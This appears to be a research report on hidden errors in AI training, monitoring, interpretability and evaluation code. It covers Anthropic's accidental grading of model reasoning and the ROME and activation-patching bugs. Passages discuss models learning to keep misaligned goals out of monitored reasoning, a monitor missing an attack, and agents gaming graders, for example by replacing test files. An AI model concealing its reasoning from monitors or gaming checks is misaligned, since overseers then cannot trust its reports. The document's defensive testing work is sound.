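The error still weakened one reason for Anthropic's moderate confidence in its monitoring, which was that the model seemed bad at keeping secrets. Training on the reasoning could improve that skill. The accidental exposure was a much weaker version of training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic considered doing that to test secret-keeping more thoroughly, but rejected the idea because the model would probably become unrealistically good at keeping secrets.

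Anthropic still rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its main findings included errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

Correcting the code does not repair models already trained with it, because any habit of leaving things out of their reasoning remains. The habit may also spread to new models, because Anthropic starts their training on reasoning from older ones. Some earlier models in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also passed through filters that had access to the reasoning, which Anthropic lists as a second exception to its rule.

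In its criticism, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI later found its graders had also read the reasoning of some of its recent models, including in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how easily the models could be monitored, but this evidence does not rule out that the models learned to suppress rare statements, such as mentions of misaligned goals.

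### Finding the error with 100 samples

Redwood Research argued that the larger error should have been easy to find. Somebody could have taken 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code or reward model received. If a share *q* of all episodes is faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^100

The table gives this chance for three values of *q*, along with the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

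| Share of episodes exposed | Chance of at least one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood was right about the larger error, since an audit of 100 episodes would have found about eight with exposed reasoning. Redwood also recognized that the same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, and suggested looking more closely at influential parts of training, such as the end, where that error was concentrated.

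Sampling by type of task would help more. The smaller error occurred only in requests for long reports on misuse. If it affected every episode of that type, reading one example of each type would have revealed it, however rare the type was in the training run. If it affected only a few, the auditor would need more examples per type.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes the fault. Redwood stated this condition explicitly, because someone checking whether the rewards are fair may not realize that the reasoning should not be there. If an auditor notices only one exposed episode in ten, the chance of finding the larger error with 100 samples drops from 99.98% to 55%. Anthropic did check its training tasks in advance, but it describes that check as a search for rewards that a model could exploit or that did not match the instructions, which are different faults from reasoning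 being passed to the wrong program.

Developers may also lack a representative sample of episodes to read before the first training run. Redwood accepted that this could have made the error hard to catch before Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but argued that an audit of those models would have protected Mythos Preview. It estimated that one person could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks.

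Redwood also proposed an automated check that can cover many more episodes. It changes the reasoning in a saved episode, keeps the actions and final answer the same, and recalculates the reward. The reasoning should not affect the reward, so any change in the reward reveals a fault. This is a form of metamorphic testing, and it does not require knowing the correct reward.

With ordinary reward code, one changed reward is enough to show that the reasoning affects the reward. A language model used as a grader may give the same episode different scores, so the check has to compare averages. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reasoning shifts them by 0.1 points on average. Detecting that shift with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,600 scores for each version. Smaller shifts take far more scores to detect and might still affect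 a long training run.

In some of the altered episodes, the replacement text should include an admission of cheating, because swapping one routine calculation for another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader would penalize such an admission. The check can also pass reward code that receives the reasoning but ignores it. That code is harmless until someone replaces it with a preference model that uses its whole input.

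## An inconsistency in the code of the ROME editing method

Silent errors also occur in interpretability software, which researchers use to study how a model works internally. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), one of the best-known interpretability tools, had such an error for about two years. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME to test a theory about where language models store facts. ROME edits one fact by slightly changing one layer of the model. For example, it can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. If the model also gives the new fact when the prompt is worded differently, and unrelated facts stay the same, this supports the theory that such layers store facts.

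### Keys, values and the update

Each layer of these models contains a two-step network. The first step turns the model's internal state at a token into a long list of numbers, and the second multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, *W*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory that takes a key, the vector that stands for the subject, and returns a value, the vector that carries facts about the subject. They read the key at the subject's last token in a middle layer, a choice they based on activation patching experiments.

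Because the key changes with the preceding text, ROME puts about 50 short random prefixes before the subject and averages the resulting keys. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict the new answer without changing much else about the subject. With *k* for the averaged key and *v* for the new value, the update is

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The term *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the layer's current value. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes which keys occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys share, which protects other facts. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the key *k* produces exactly *v*.

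Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The main score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, how often it does so for rephrased prompts, and how often the true answer stays more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and 91.5 on EleutherAI's GPT-J. No other method scored above 69 on either model.

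### Edits that broke the model

In early 2024, several groups reported that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. The edited model might repeat one word endlessly, fail at unrelated tasks and forget earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) treated this sudden failure as a limit on how far methods such as ROME could scale.

Two teams then independently traced the failures to ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first looked for the cause in the mathematics and found no reason for such large updates. They then found that the code computed a different formula. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same fault by comparing the parts of the update in edits that broke the model with those in edits that did not.

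ROME's code calculates the two halves of the update in separate functions. One averages the key over the prefixed prompts, while the other runs the prompt once without a prefix. With *b* for this bare key, the code computed

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wb*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*b*)

The denominator in the published formula combines *k* with itself, so it is positive for any nonzero key. The code combines two different vectors instead, so the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update very large.

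A made-up example with two-number keys shows the effect. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula, and the layer has a single output that the edit should raise by 2. The averaged key is (3, 1).

| Calculation | Bare key | Denominator | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | not used | 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Code, bare key similar to the average | (2.8, 1.2) | 3×2.8 + 1×1.2 = 9.6 | (0.63, 0.21) |
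| Code, very different bare key | (0.1, −0.26) | 3×0.1 − 1×0.26 = 0.04 | (150, 50) |

For an unrelated subject with the key (1, −2.5), the published formula changes the output by 0.1, and the code in the last row changes it by 25. A real model passes such distorted outputs on to its later layers.

The faulty edit still works on the prompt an evaluator would probably try first. For the bare key in the last row, the output rises by 150×0.1 − 50×0.26 = 2, as intended. This holds in general because the denominator cancels when the new weights act on *b*. A test that only checked whether the model had learned the new fact would therefore have passed the edits that broke the model.

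### Which edits failed

Yang and colleagues measured the denominators in three models, along with each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. The perplexities after editing are the highest they found among edits that had broken the model under the original code. The last column shows the same edits made with C-ROME, their version of the code that uses the averaged key throughout.

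| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, breaking edits | Perplexity before editing | After original ROME | After C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

The updates that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J appear to have been roughly 500 times as large as normal ones, based on dividing the average numerators by the average denominators. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that their fix made the updates orders of magnitude smaller.

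The code used mismatched keys in every edit, but this rarely mattered because the two keys were usually similar. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that broke the model had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. These models represent the first token very differently from later ones. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of first position, so its averaged key is very different from its bare key.

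Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models broke too. With the marker in place, only 21 edits in CounterFact broke Llama 2, and their subjects ended in a full stop. Yang and colleagues did not find out why these edits failed.

Such edits are rare, so they barely affected average scores. The set of breaking edits for GPT-2 XL apparently contained 77 facts, about one in 285 of those in CounterFact. The standard test restores the model after each edit, so a breaking edit affects only one result. If the model is not restored between edits, a breaking edit ruins everything that follows. At this rate, a random series has about an even chance of including a breaking edit within 200 edits and is almost certain to include one within 2,000.

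The choice of dataset could also hide the error. In an earlier version of *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and Anumanchipalli saw models break when edited with CounterFact but not with zsRE, a set of questions. They suspected that the style of the prompts or the one-word edits caused the difference. Yang's result suggests why both might matter, since a question such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" does not begin with its subject.

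### Results of the two repairs

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making the keys consistent. Their main version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as Meng and colleagues had intended, and p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere. They made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with each version, first separately and then one after another in the same model.

| Measure on GPT-J | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
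|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, separate edits | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Overall score, sequential edits | 57.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| New answer ahead, sequential (%) | 62.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| New answer ahead when rephrased, sequential (%) | 59.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Similar subjects unaffected, sequential (%) | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 |

The original code's score of 57.5% after sequential edits is close to chance. Each score comes from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so a model producing nonsense could be right about half the time. With r-ROME, the model retained nearly all the new facts and much more of its ability on general language tasks than with the original code.

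The repaired method, r-ROME, left similar subjects unaffected 80.6% of the time after separate edits but only 59.5% after sequential ones. The paper's claim that r-ROME allows large-scale sequential editing without loss of performance is therefore too strong. The paper itself reports in its limitations section that general performance still declines and that the updates keep growing.

Yang and colleagues also found that C-ROME no longer damaged the models when making the edits that had previously broken them, but often failed to insert the new fact. It succeeded in 5.2% of these cases on GPT-2 XL, 30.6% on GPT-J and 18.7% on Llama 2 7B, although it usually succeeds in more than 90% of normal cases.

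In the numerical example, the published formula changes the weights by (0.6, 0.2), which raises the output for the averaged key by the intended 2. The output for the bare key (0.1, −0.26) rises by only 0.008. The edit is stored under the averaged key, which the model does not produce when the subject comes first.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested these edits with a random prefix before the prompt. Success rose to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% on Llama 2 7B, but the new fact carried over to rephrased prompts in only 17% to 33% of these cases. Adding a prefix makes the test match the editing procedure, but users do not usually put random text before their questions.

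This matters when developers use editing to remove dangerous or private information, a use of ROME that researchers have studied. Suppose a developer edits GPT-2 XL to replace a harmful fact about a one-word subject and tests the result only with prefixed prompts. The test could show success even though a user who starts a prompt with the subject would still get the harmful answer. The original code did replace the answer to prompts without a prefix, but it could destroy the rest of the model.

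### What the correction changed

Both repairs kept ROME's method and nearly eliminated the cases where a single edit broke the model. The main earlier conclusion to change was that the method inherently causes this damage. The correction also explains why some facts had seemed impossible to edit safely.

The repair hardly changed the original evidence about where models store facts. For 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the overall score was 89.4 with the original code and 89.2 with r-ROME. The repair does not address whether successful editing shows where a fact is stored.

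Model editing also has several limits unrelated to the mismatched keys. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact at a time, and its edits work in only one direction. For example, editing a model to add the fact that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark does not add the fact that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle.

Long series of edits also still degrade models. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to excessive optimization of internal activations and continuous growth of the edited weights. Two years after the ROME repairs, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were still working on the problem in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, with tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language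 Models* reports that methods which change a model's weights consistently damage its core abilities. In its tests, a simple system that retrieves the new facts when needed did better in every condition.

### The original code as a baseline

Papers that propose new editing methods still compare them with ROME. The clearest sign that the faulty version remains in use is in a 2026 paper by Xu, Ma and colleagues. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* cites the mismatched keys as a cause of failure, but links to the original code for its ROME baseline. That repository's introductory page, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, has no warning about the fault.

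Xu and colleagues ran their comparisons with *EasyEdit*, a widely used toolkit. Its 2024 documentation lists ROME and r-ROME as separate methods, so users had to know about the fault to choose r-ROME, the repaired version. After 4,000 sequential edits, ROME scored zero on every editing measure in all three models tested.

Those zeros should not be attributed to the mismatched keys. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, also scored zero. Two of the three models were Llama models, whose start marker usually prevents the near-zero denominator. The new method's lead over its strongest competitor, AlphaEdit, does not depend on the ROME result. On CounterFact, the new method retained 98.9% of the edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit.

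The fault could matter more in *EvoEdit* (2025), where ROME scored between 51% and 55% on the three main measures for GPT-2 XL, close to the broken GPT-J's results. If those scores came from the original code, a repaired baseline might have scored much higher. New work still applies ROME repeatedly to the same model, as in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), which tests a way to undo edits. In such experiments, readers cannot tell from the name "ROME" alone which formula the code computed.

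## Errors in activation patching

Meng and colleagues used activation patching to decide which layer ROME should edit. A faulty edit may become obvious when the model starts producing nonsense, but a faulty patching result is harder to recognize because nobody knows beforehand which parts of a model should matter.

### A patching experiment step by step

A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", which a capable model continues with "Mary". To find the parts of the model responsible, researchers run it three times, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe:

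1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and the software saves its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right continuation is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the software overwrites one internal value with the value from the clean run.

The copied value is often the output of an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. If copying it pushes the model back toward "Mary", the head probably helps to find the answer. Researchers can measure this with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John":

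effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The effect is then 3/6 = 0.5, so the head restores half of the lost preference for "Mary". Repeating the experiment for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, shows which heads matter for this task.

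A map made by activation patching covers only what differs between the two input sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching does not reveal parts of the model that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that recognize that the text is English.

### Coding faults that don't stop the program

Patching code copies arrays of numbers between places of the same size, so copying an array to the wrong place often causes no error message.

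Patching code can be off by one layer. Some software stores 13 states per token for a 12-layer model, because it also counts the input to the first layer. If the saving code counts this input and the patching code does not, the software can overwrite the eighth layer's output with the seventh's. The two are usually similar, so the model still writes sensible text, but the patch has removed whatever the eighth layer added.

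An extra start token can shift every position, and a researcher who doesn't count it will patch the token before the intended one. Library updates can also shift positions. According to *Releases*, the release notes of the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, version 2.9.0 stopped adding the start token by default for Bloom models. A script that uses fixed positions for those models could then patch the wrong token.

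Prompts of unequal length cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher corrupts the sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Annika", which the tokenizer splits in two:

| Position | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sentence | , | John | gave | milk | to | |
| Corrupted sentence | , | Ann | ika | gave | milk | to |

The researcher wants to test a head in the last layer that helps predict "Mary" at the final "to". The logit difference is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, where neither name occurs twice. A correct patch would raise it from 0 to 1.8, an effect of 0.6 (1.8 / 3).

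The code saves the head's output at position 13 of the clean sentence and inserts it at position 13 ("milk") of the corrupted one. The model makes its prediction at position 14, and no later layer can carry the value there, so the difference and the effect both stay at 0. A reader would conclude that the head plays no role, although it supplies more than half of the preference for "Mary". If the task were producing harmful instructions, this mistake would give false assurance about the head.

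Averaging over sentence pairs can hide the fault. If 30% of the pairs have unequal lengths, the average effect is 0.42, which looks like an ordinary moderate result. Counting positions from the end of the sentence would align the final word but misalign every word before the changed name. Zhang and Nanda avoid the problem by replacing words only with others that have the same number of tokens.

### Documented faults

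The library's version of a model can also differ from the original. TransformerLens has traditionally rebuilt each model in its own code, while another library, NNsight, runs Hugging Face's code and gives researchers access to the model's internal values. Dumas (2025), who introduces *nnterp*, a library built on NNsight, notes that rebuilding a model can introduce numerical differences. A researcher may then be explaining a slightly different model from the one other people use.

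TransformerLens's developers have corrected several such differences. Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a copy of the release notes, reports that version 2.2.0 greatly improved accuracy and that the developers urged everyone to update immediately. The changes made the GPT-2 code match Hugging Face's exactly and restored a term missing from the attention calculation at 4-bit precision. The developers later corrected a scaling factor for Gemma 2 and a constant that Llama 3.1 uses to encode word positions. Version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's original weights by default. These release notes do not list any published results that changed.

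Running the original code is also risky because that code can change. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, Qwen and Llama layers started returning their values directly instead of inside a tuple. Code that still took the first item of the tuple could now get the values for only the first prompt. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but does not identify them. The automatic tests in nnterp caught the change on the first day.

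*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) describes a suspected patching fault. Marín gave models the same question followed by either a right or a wrong one-token answer. The software then copied the internal state from the run with the right answer into the other run, one layer at a time. The average effect was near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B, and Mistral 7B showed no consistent effect. In StableLM-2, the average effect was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 for one group of questions. Marín attributed the StableLM-2 result to faulty code, excluded that model, and concluded from the other two that patching a single layer does not locate the source of the difference.

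The results Marín kept may be faulty too. The two prompts differ only in their last token, and in these models a token's state does not depend on later tokens. Replacing the complete state that enters any layer should therefore make the rest of the run identical to the run with the right answer, giving an effect of 1 at every layer. The values near 0 point to an error, as the 1.38 does, and would be expected if the patch never reached its target. Unless the code copied less than the paper describes, these results cannot support Marín's conclusion.

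In the same study, Qwen2's tokenizer split some of the answers into several tokens, so the software read the internal state at the wrong position. Qwen2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, showed no difference between right and wrong answers. Marín warns against concluding that a model of this size is too small to process such facts, and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters did show a difference.

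*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also has a published correction because of a library bug. The affected analysis examined a small model's weights, without patching, to measure how strongly attention heads in the second layer read from heads in the first. The measure used the norm (overall size) of a product of matrices. To save time, the library changed the order of multiplication, which preserves some quantities, such as the sum of the product's diagonal, but not the norm. For example, if *A* is all zeros except for a 1 in its top right corner, and *B* is all zeros except for a 1 in its top left, then *AB* contains only zeros but *BA* does not.

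The error made the mechanism look simpler than it was. The paper described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the original diagram, these heads relied on a single first-layer head. The corrected diagram shows that two of them also rely on another first-layer head. The main finding still holds because the connection to the original head is just as important as before.

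Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) report in *Human Interventions as Labels* that they caught five harness bugs before publication, two of which "would have manufactured a conclusion". They were studying why AI agents ask unnecessary questions, and changed models' internal values to find where the decision to ask is made. In one model, OLMo-3, the software failed to stop at the end of a reply and attached the next speaker's label to it, turning "d1" into "d1user". The parser misread these replies, which made the unedited model look worse and every edited version look better by comparison. The researchers found the bug because the unedited model's results did not match its behavior in the data they first collected.

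These are few documented cases for such a widely used method, possibly because serious coding errors are rare. Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the two-name task support this explanation, since all the heads they detected belonged to the mechanism that an earlier team had mapped. This would be unlikely if either team had regularly patched the wrong words.

The other explanation is that few people check. A wrong benchmark score may conflict with the developer's published figure, as LLaMA's MMLU score did, but a newly discovered mechanism has no official result for comparison. This explanation seems more likely for newer models and libraries, because the agreement between teams concerns GPT-2 small, one of the most studied models.

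### Results that depend on the method

Correct code can also give misleading results. Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the tokens that named the subject, and their results pointed to a group of early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL, using either noise or a different subject, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but changing the subject did not. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

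On the two-name task, noise made a helpful head look harmful. This head normally signals that a name has occurred before, but it largely stopped doing so when noise was added to the name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not reach with ordinary text, and they recommend replacing words instead. They don't dismiss all results obtained with noise, since replacing words gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

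Measuring effects by probability can also make harmful heads easy to miss. If the corrupted model gives "Mary" a probability of 1%, a harmful head can lower it by at most one percentage point. The logit difference has no lower limit, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer it.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes copy only part of a component's output, which is called subspace patching. A model may represent a feature, such as which name came first, as a direction in the space of its internal values, and subspace patching changes only the value along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction can change the model's answer even if the model does not normally use that direction for the task.

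With *a* and *b* for the component's values on two prompts, and *v* for a direction of length 1, the patched value is

patched *b* = *b* + (*v*ᵀ*a* − *v*ᵀ*b*)*v*

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. Later layers don't use the first number, which differs between the prompts. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The two outputs are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0). Copying the whole output replaces *b* with *a*, which doesn't change the answer because they differ only in the unused number.

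Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced, and the answer changes. The researcher would conclude that the model represents the feature along the diagonal, but the patch changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. An automated search identified a direction that seemed to represent the positions of the two names, but the direction was in a layer that contributed very little to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall and showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

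This may not always be an illusion. The component might contain two directions that both represent the feature but normally cancel out, in which case the patch would reveal a real mechanism by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but consider it implausible, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every layer of this type between two communicating components. They don't reject subspace patching altogether. They found a direction for the same feature in the model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and that direction passed further tests.

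### Interactions between components

Patching can also go in the opposite direction, with a corrupted value copied into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda show why this can give a different result. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, copying one head's clean value into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads to produce the answer, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one prevents the answer.

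Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general relationship:

effect of corrupting a head in the clean run = effect of restoring it in the corrupted run + interaction

The interaction measures how much a head's influence depends on the rest of the model. Restoring one of the main heads that supply the name in GPT-2 small changed the logit difference by 2.575. The interaction was −2.281, so corrupting the same head changed the difference by only 0.294. The head ranked first of 144 by one method and twelfth by the other.

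Four backup heads that also supply the name ranked between 4th and 12th when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored them, but between 15th and 128th when the researchers corrupted them. However, restoring gave effects near zero for most of the heads that detect a repeated name, because the corrupted sentences contained no repeated name.

The two methods disagreed more when the corrupted sentence used entirely new names than when it only swapped the original ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.51 with new names and 0.92 with swapped names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, agreement with new names was only 0.15.

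Backup heads can cause false assurance when a developer tries to disable a dangerous behavior, because a head that seems unimportant may take over after the developer disables the main ones. In GPT-2 small, the effect of corrupting one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads that supply the name.

Testing heads one at a time also fails to predict what happens when several change together. Corrupting the 26 heads in the known mechanism lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the mechanism was intact but pushed the model toward the wrong name when the mechanism was corrupted.

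### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test patching code on a network whose mechanism they already know. A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers then know which component performs each step, so they would notice if the patching code was off by one layer and pointed to the wrong component.

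Such networks are more useful for finding coding faults than for testing whether a method works on real models. Tracr stores each variable separately, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so components rarely interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a collection of test networks, and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method could rank every component correctly in those networks and still underrate backup heads in GPT-2. A Tracr network also would not reveal a fault in a library's code for another model, such as the wrong scaling factor for Gemma 2.

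Benchmarks based on ordinary language models are more realistic but have no complete answer key. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cites several that compare methods for locating behaviors across tasks, including MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Without an answer key, researchers often measure faithfulness, which is how well the model still performs when the software disables everything outside the proposed mechanism. Interactions affect this measure too, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that some mechanisms scored low in earlier evaluations even though they closely matched the known one.

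Researchers consider the two-name mechanism in GPT-2 small the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model. Its discoverers disabled whole groups of heads, which revealed backup heads that tests of single heads had missed. But the results a tester should expect depend on how the sentence is corrupted. When researchers corrupt heads one at a time, one induction head ranks second of 144 if the corrupted sentence uses entirely new names, but all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 if the names are swapped. A tester who used swapped names could therefore mistake correct code for faulty code.

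## Tests that would have caught these errors

Testing patching code on a known mechanism is useful only if the tester knows what result to expect, and the same is true of testing evaluation software. Ordinary software testing offers several ways to check such code, and most use inputs for which the tester knows at least something about the right output.

### Inputs with known answers

A known-answer test runs a parser or grader on a list of replies and compares its verdicts with correct ones written by a person. A program repeats the test after every code change and reports mismatches. A bare "B" reveals little, so the list needs odd but correct answers, such as a letter in bold, a fraction written as a decimal, or a number with more digits than the answer key. A reply beginning "I can determine that" would have exposed the error in Gringras's side test, where the parser mistook the pronoun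 "I" for an answer. The test misses errors in formats that nobody thought to include, so testers should add real replies from each new model.

Calculations can also be tested on data whose correct answer is known. To check METR's curve-fitting code, a tester could choose a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8, generate artificial passes and failures from that curve, and see whether the code recovers both numbers. The artificial data should match the real data in size and weighting. The faulty code's slopes, averaged over many such data sets, would have been too low.

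A short test for ROME could have checked whether the edited layer's output for the averaged key matched the value the edit should store. In the example with two-number keys, the published formula raises that output by exactly 2. The faulty code raises it by 500 when the two keys are very different, but by only about 2.08 when they are similar, so a test that allowed a 5% error would have missed the bug with similar keys.

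### Solutions that must pass and agents that must fail

A reference solution is an answer to a task that the tester knows is correct. The harness runs it in the same environment as an agent's work, and the grader must give it a passing grade. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task. Running a reference solution regularly would have caught the CORE-Bench task whose dataset had disappeared from the web.

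Testing graders on borderline solutions also helps. According to Anthropic, METR found tasks where the instructions gave a target score but the grader required a higher one, so agents that followed the instructions failed. A test solution that scored exactly the target would have revealed this.

Testing a grader with one reference solution doesn't show whether it accepts other correct solutions. In SWE-bench, the project's own fix passed even when the tests required a function name that the instructions didn't mention. A second solution written by someone who has read only the instructions is a better check.

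Testers also need to run agents that should fail. An agent that returns empty replies would have exposed the flaw in TauBench's grading of impossible requests before release. Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that copies the whole database into its reply, which passes a further 2% of the airline tasks because their graders only search the reply for certain text. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the test files with a check that always succeeds, even though the files were in a password-protected archive.

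A grader that rejects empty submissions may still accept incorrect ones. CVE-Bench included a database attack in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. Its grader checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, whether or not the database executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%. A tester can catch this kind of fault by giving the grader an attack that contains the command but doesn't work.

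### Comparing two results

In a differential test, the tester runs two independent implementations on the same input and investigates any disagreement, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Such comparisons exposed the MMLU discrepancy and the safety institutes' parsing error. If both implementations read the same stored replies, random variation in the model can't explain a disagreement. The tester should compare verdicts item by item, because errors in opposite directions can leave the totals almost equal.

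Differential tests miss faults that both implementations share. The leaderboard's DROP code had inherited its faults from the official version, and METR's two harnesses fed the same curve-fitting code.

Metamorphic tests, such as Redwood Research's proposed check on rewards, change an input in a way that should not affect the output. A tester can also reorder the answer options along with the answer key, or rename a folder. Microsoft (2026) tested which cloud service an agent would choose if the prompt didn't name one, and the agent chose Microsoft's own service, Azure. But the test ran under a user account called "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, so Microsoft could not tell whether the choice reflected the agent's natural tendency. Rerunning the test under a neutral account name would have helped settle the question.

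Metamorphic tests cannot detect an error that affects both versions of an input equally. For instance, a grader that fails every reply will pass any test that checks whether two versions of a reply get the same grade.

### Planted positives and seeded errors

A reference solution usually bypasses the model, so it cannot reveal a wrong chat template or a fault in the serving software. A planted positive is a model that the tester knows has the capability or fault being tested for, such as a copy fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, and it goes through the whole pipeline. If the pipeline reports that this copy refuses everything, a high refusal rate for another model is only weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

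Other kinds of software need different test cases with known results. Running a training recipe with a known outcome could have revealed the DeepSpeed bug. Testing Anthropic's monitor on transcripts of known attacks, with the model's persuasive reasoning left in, could have shown that it would miss an attack like the one by Mythos 5.

Planted positives are often too easy to detect. A pipeline that flags a model that helps with every harmful request might still miss one that does so 1% of the time. A tester can make the check harder by including five harmful replies in a set of 500 and seeing whether the measured rate is 1%.

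Mutation testing uses seeded errors to test the checks themselves. The tester inserts one fault at a time into a copy of the software, runs all the checks and counts how many faults they catch. *GateTruth* (2026) uses this method on benchmarks for chip design, to see whether their tests reject faulty designs. It excluded 96 of the 1,245 altered designs because they would not compile, and rejecting code that can't run is not evidence of good tests. *TestJack* (2026) describes a similar check for coding benchmarks. The check alters code that an agent has written, and if the benchmark's tests still pass, they don't cover the altered behavior.

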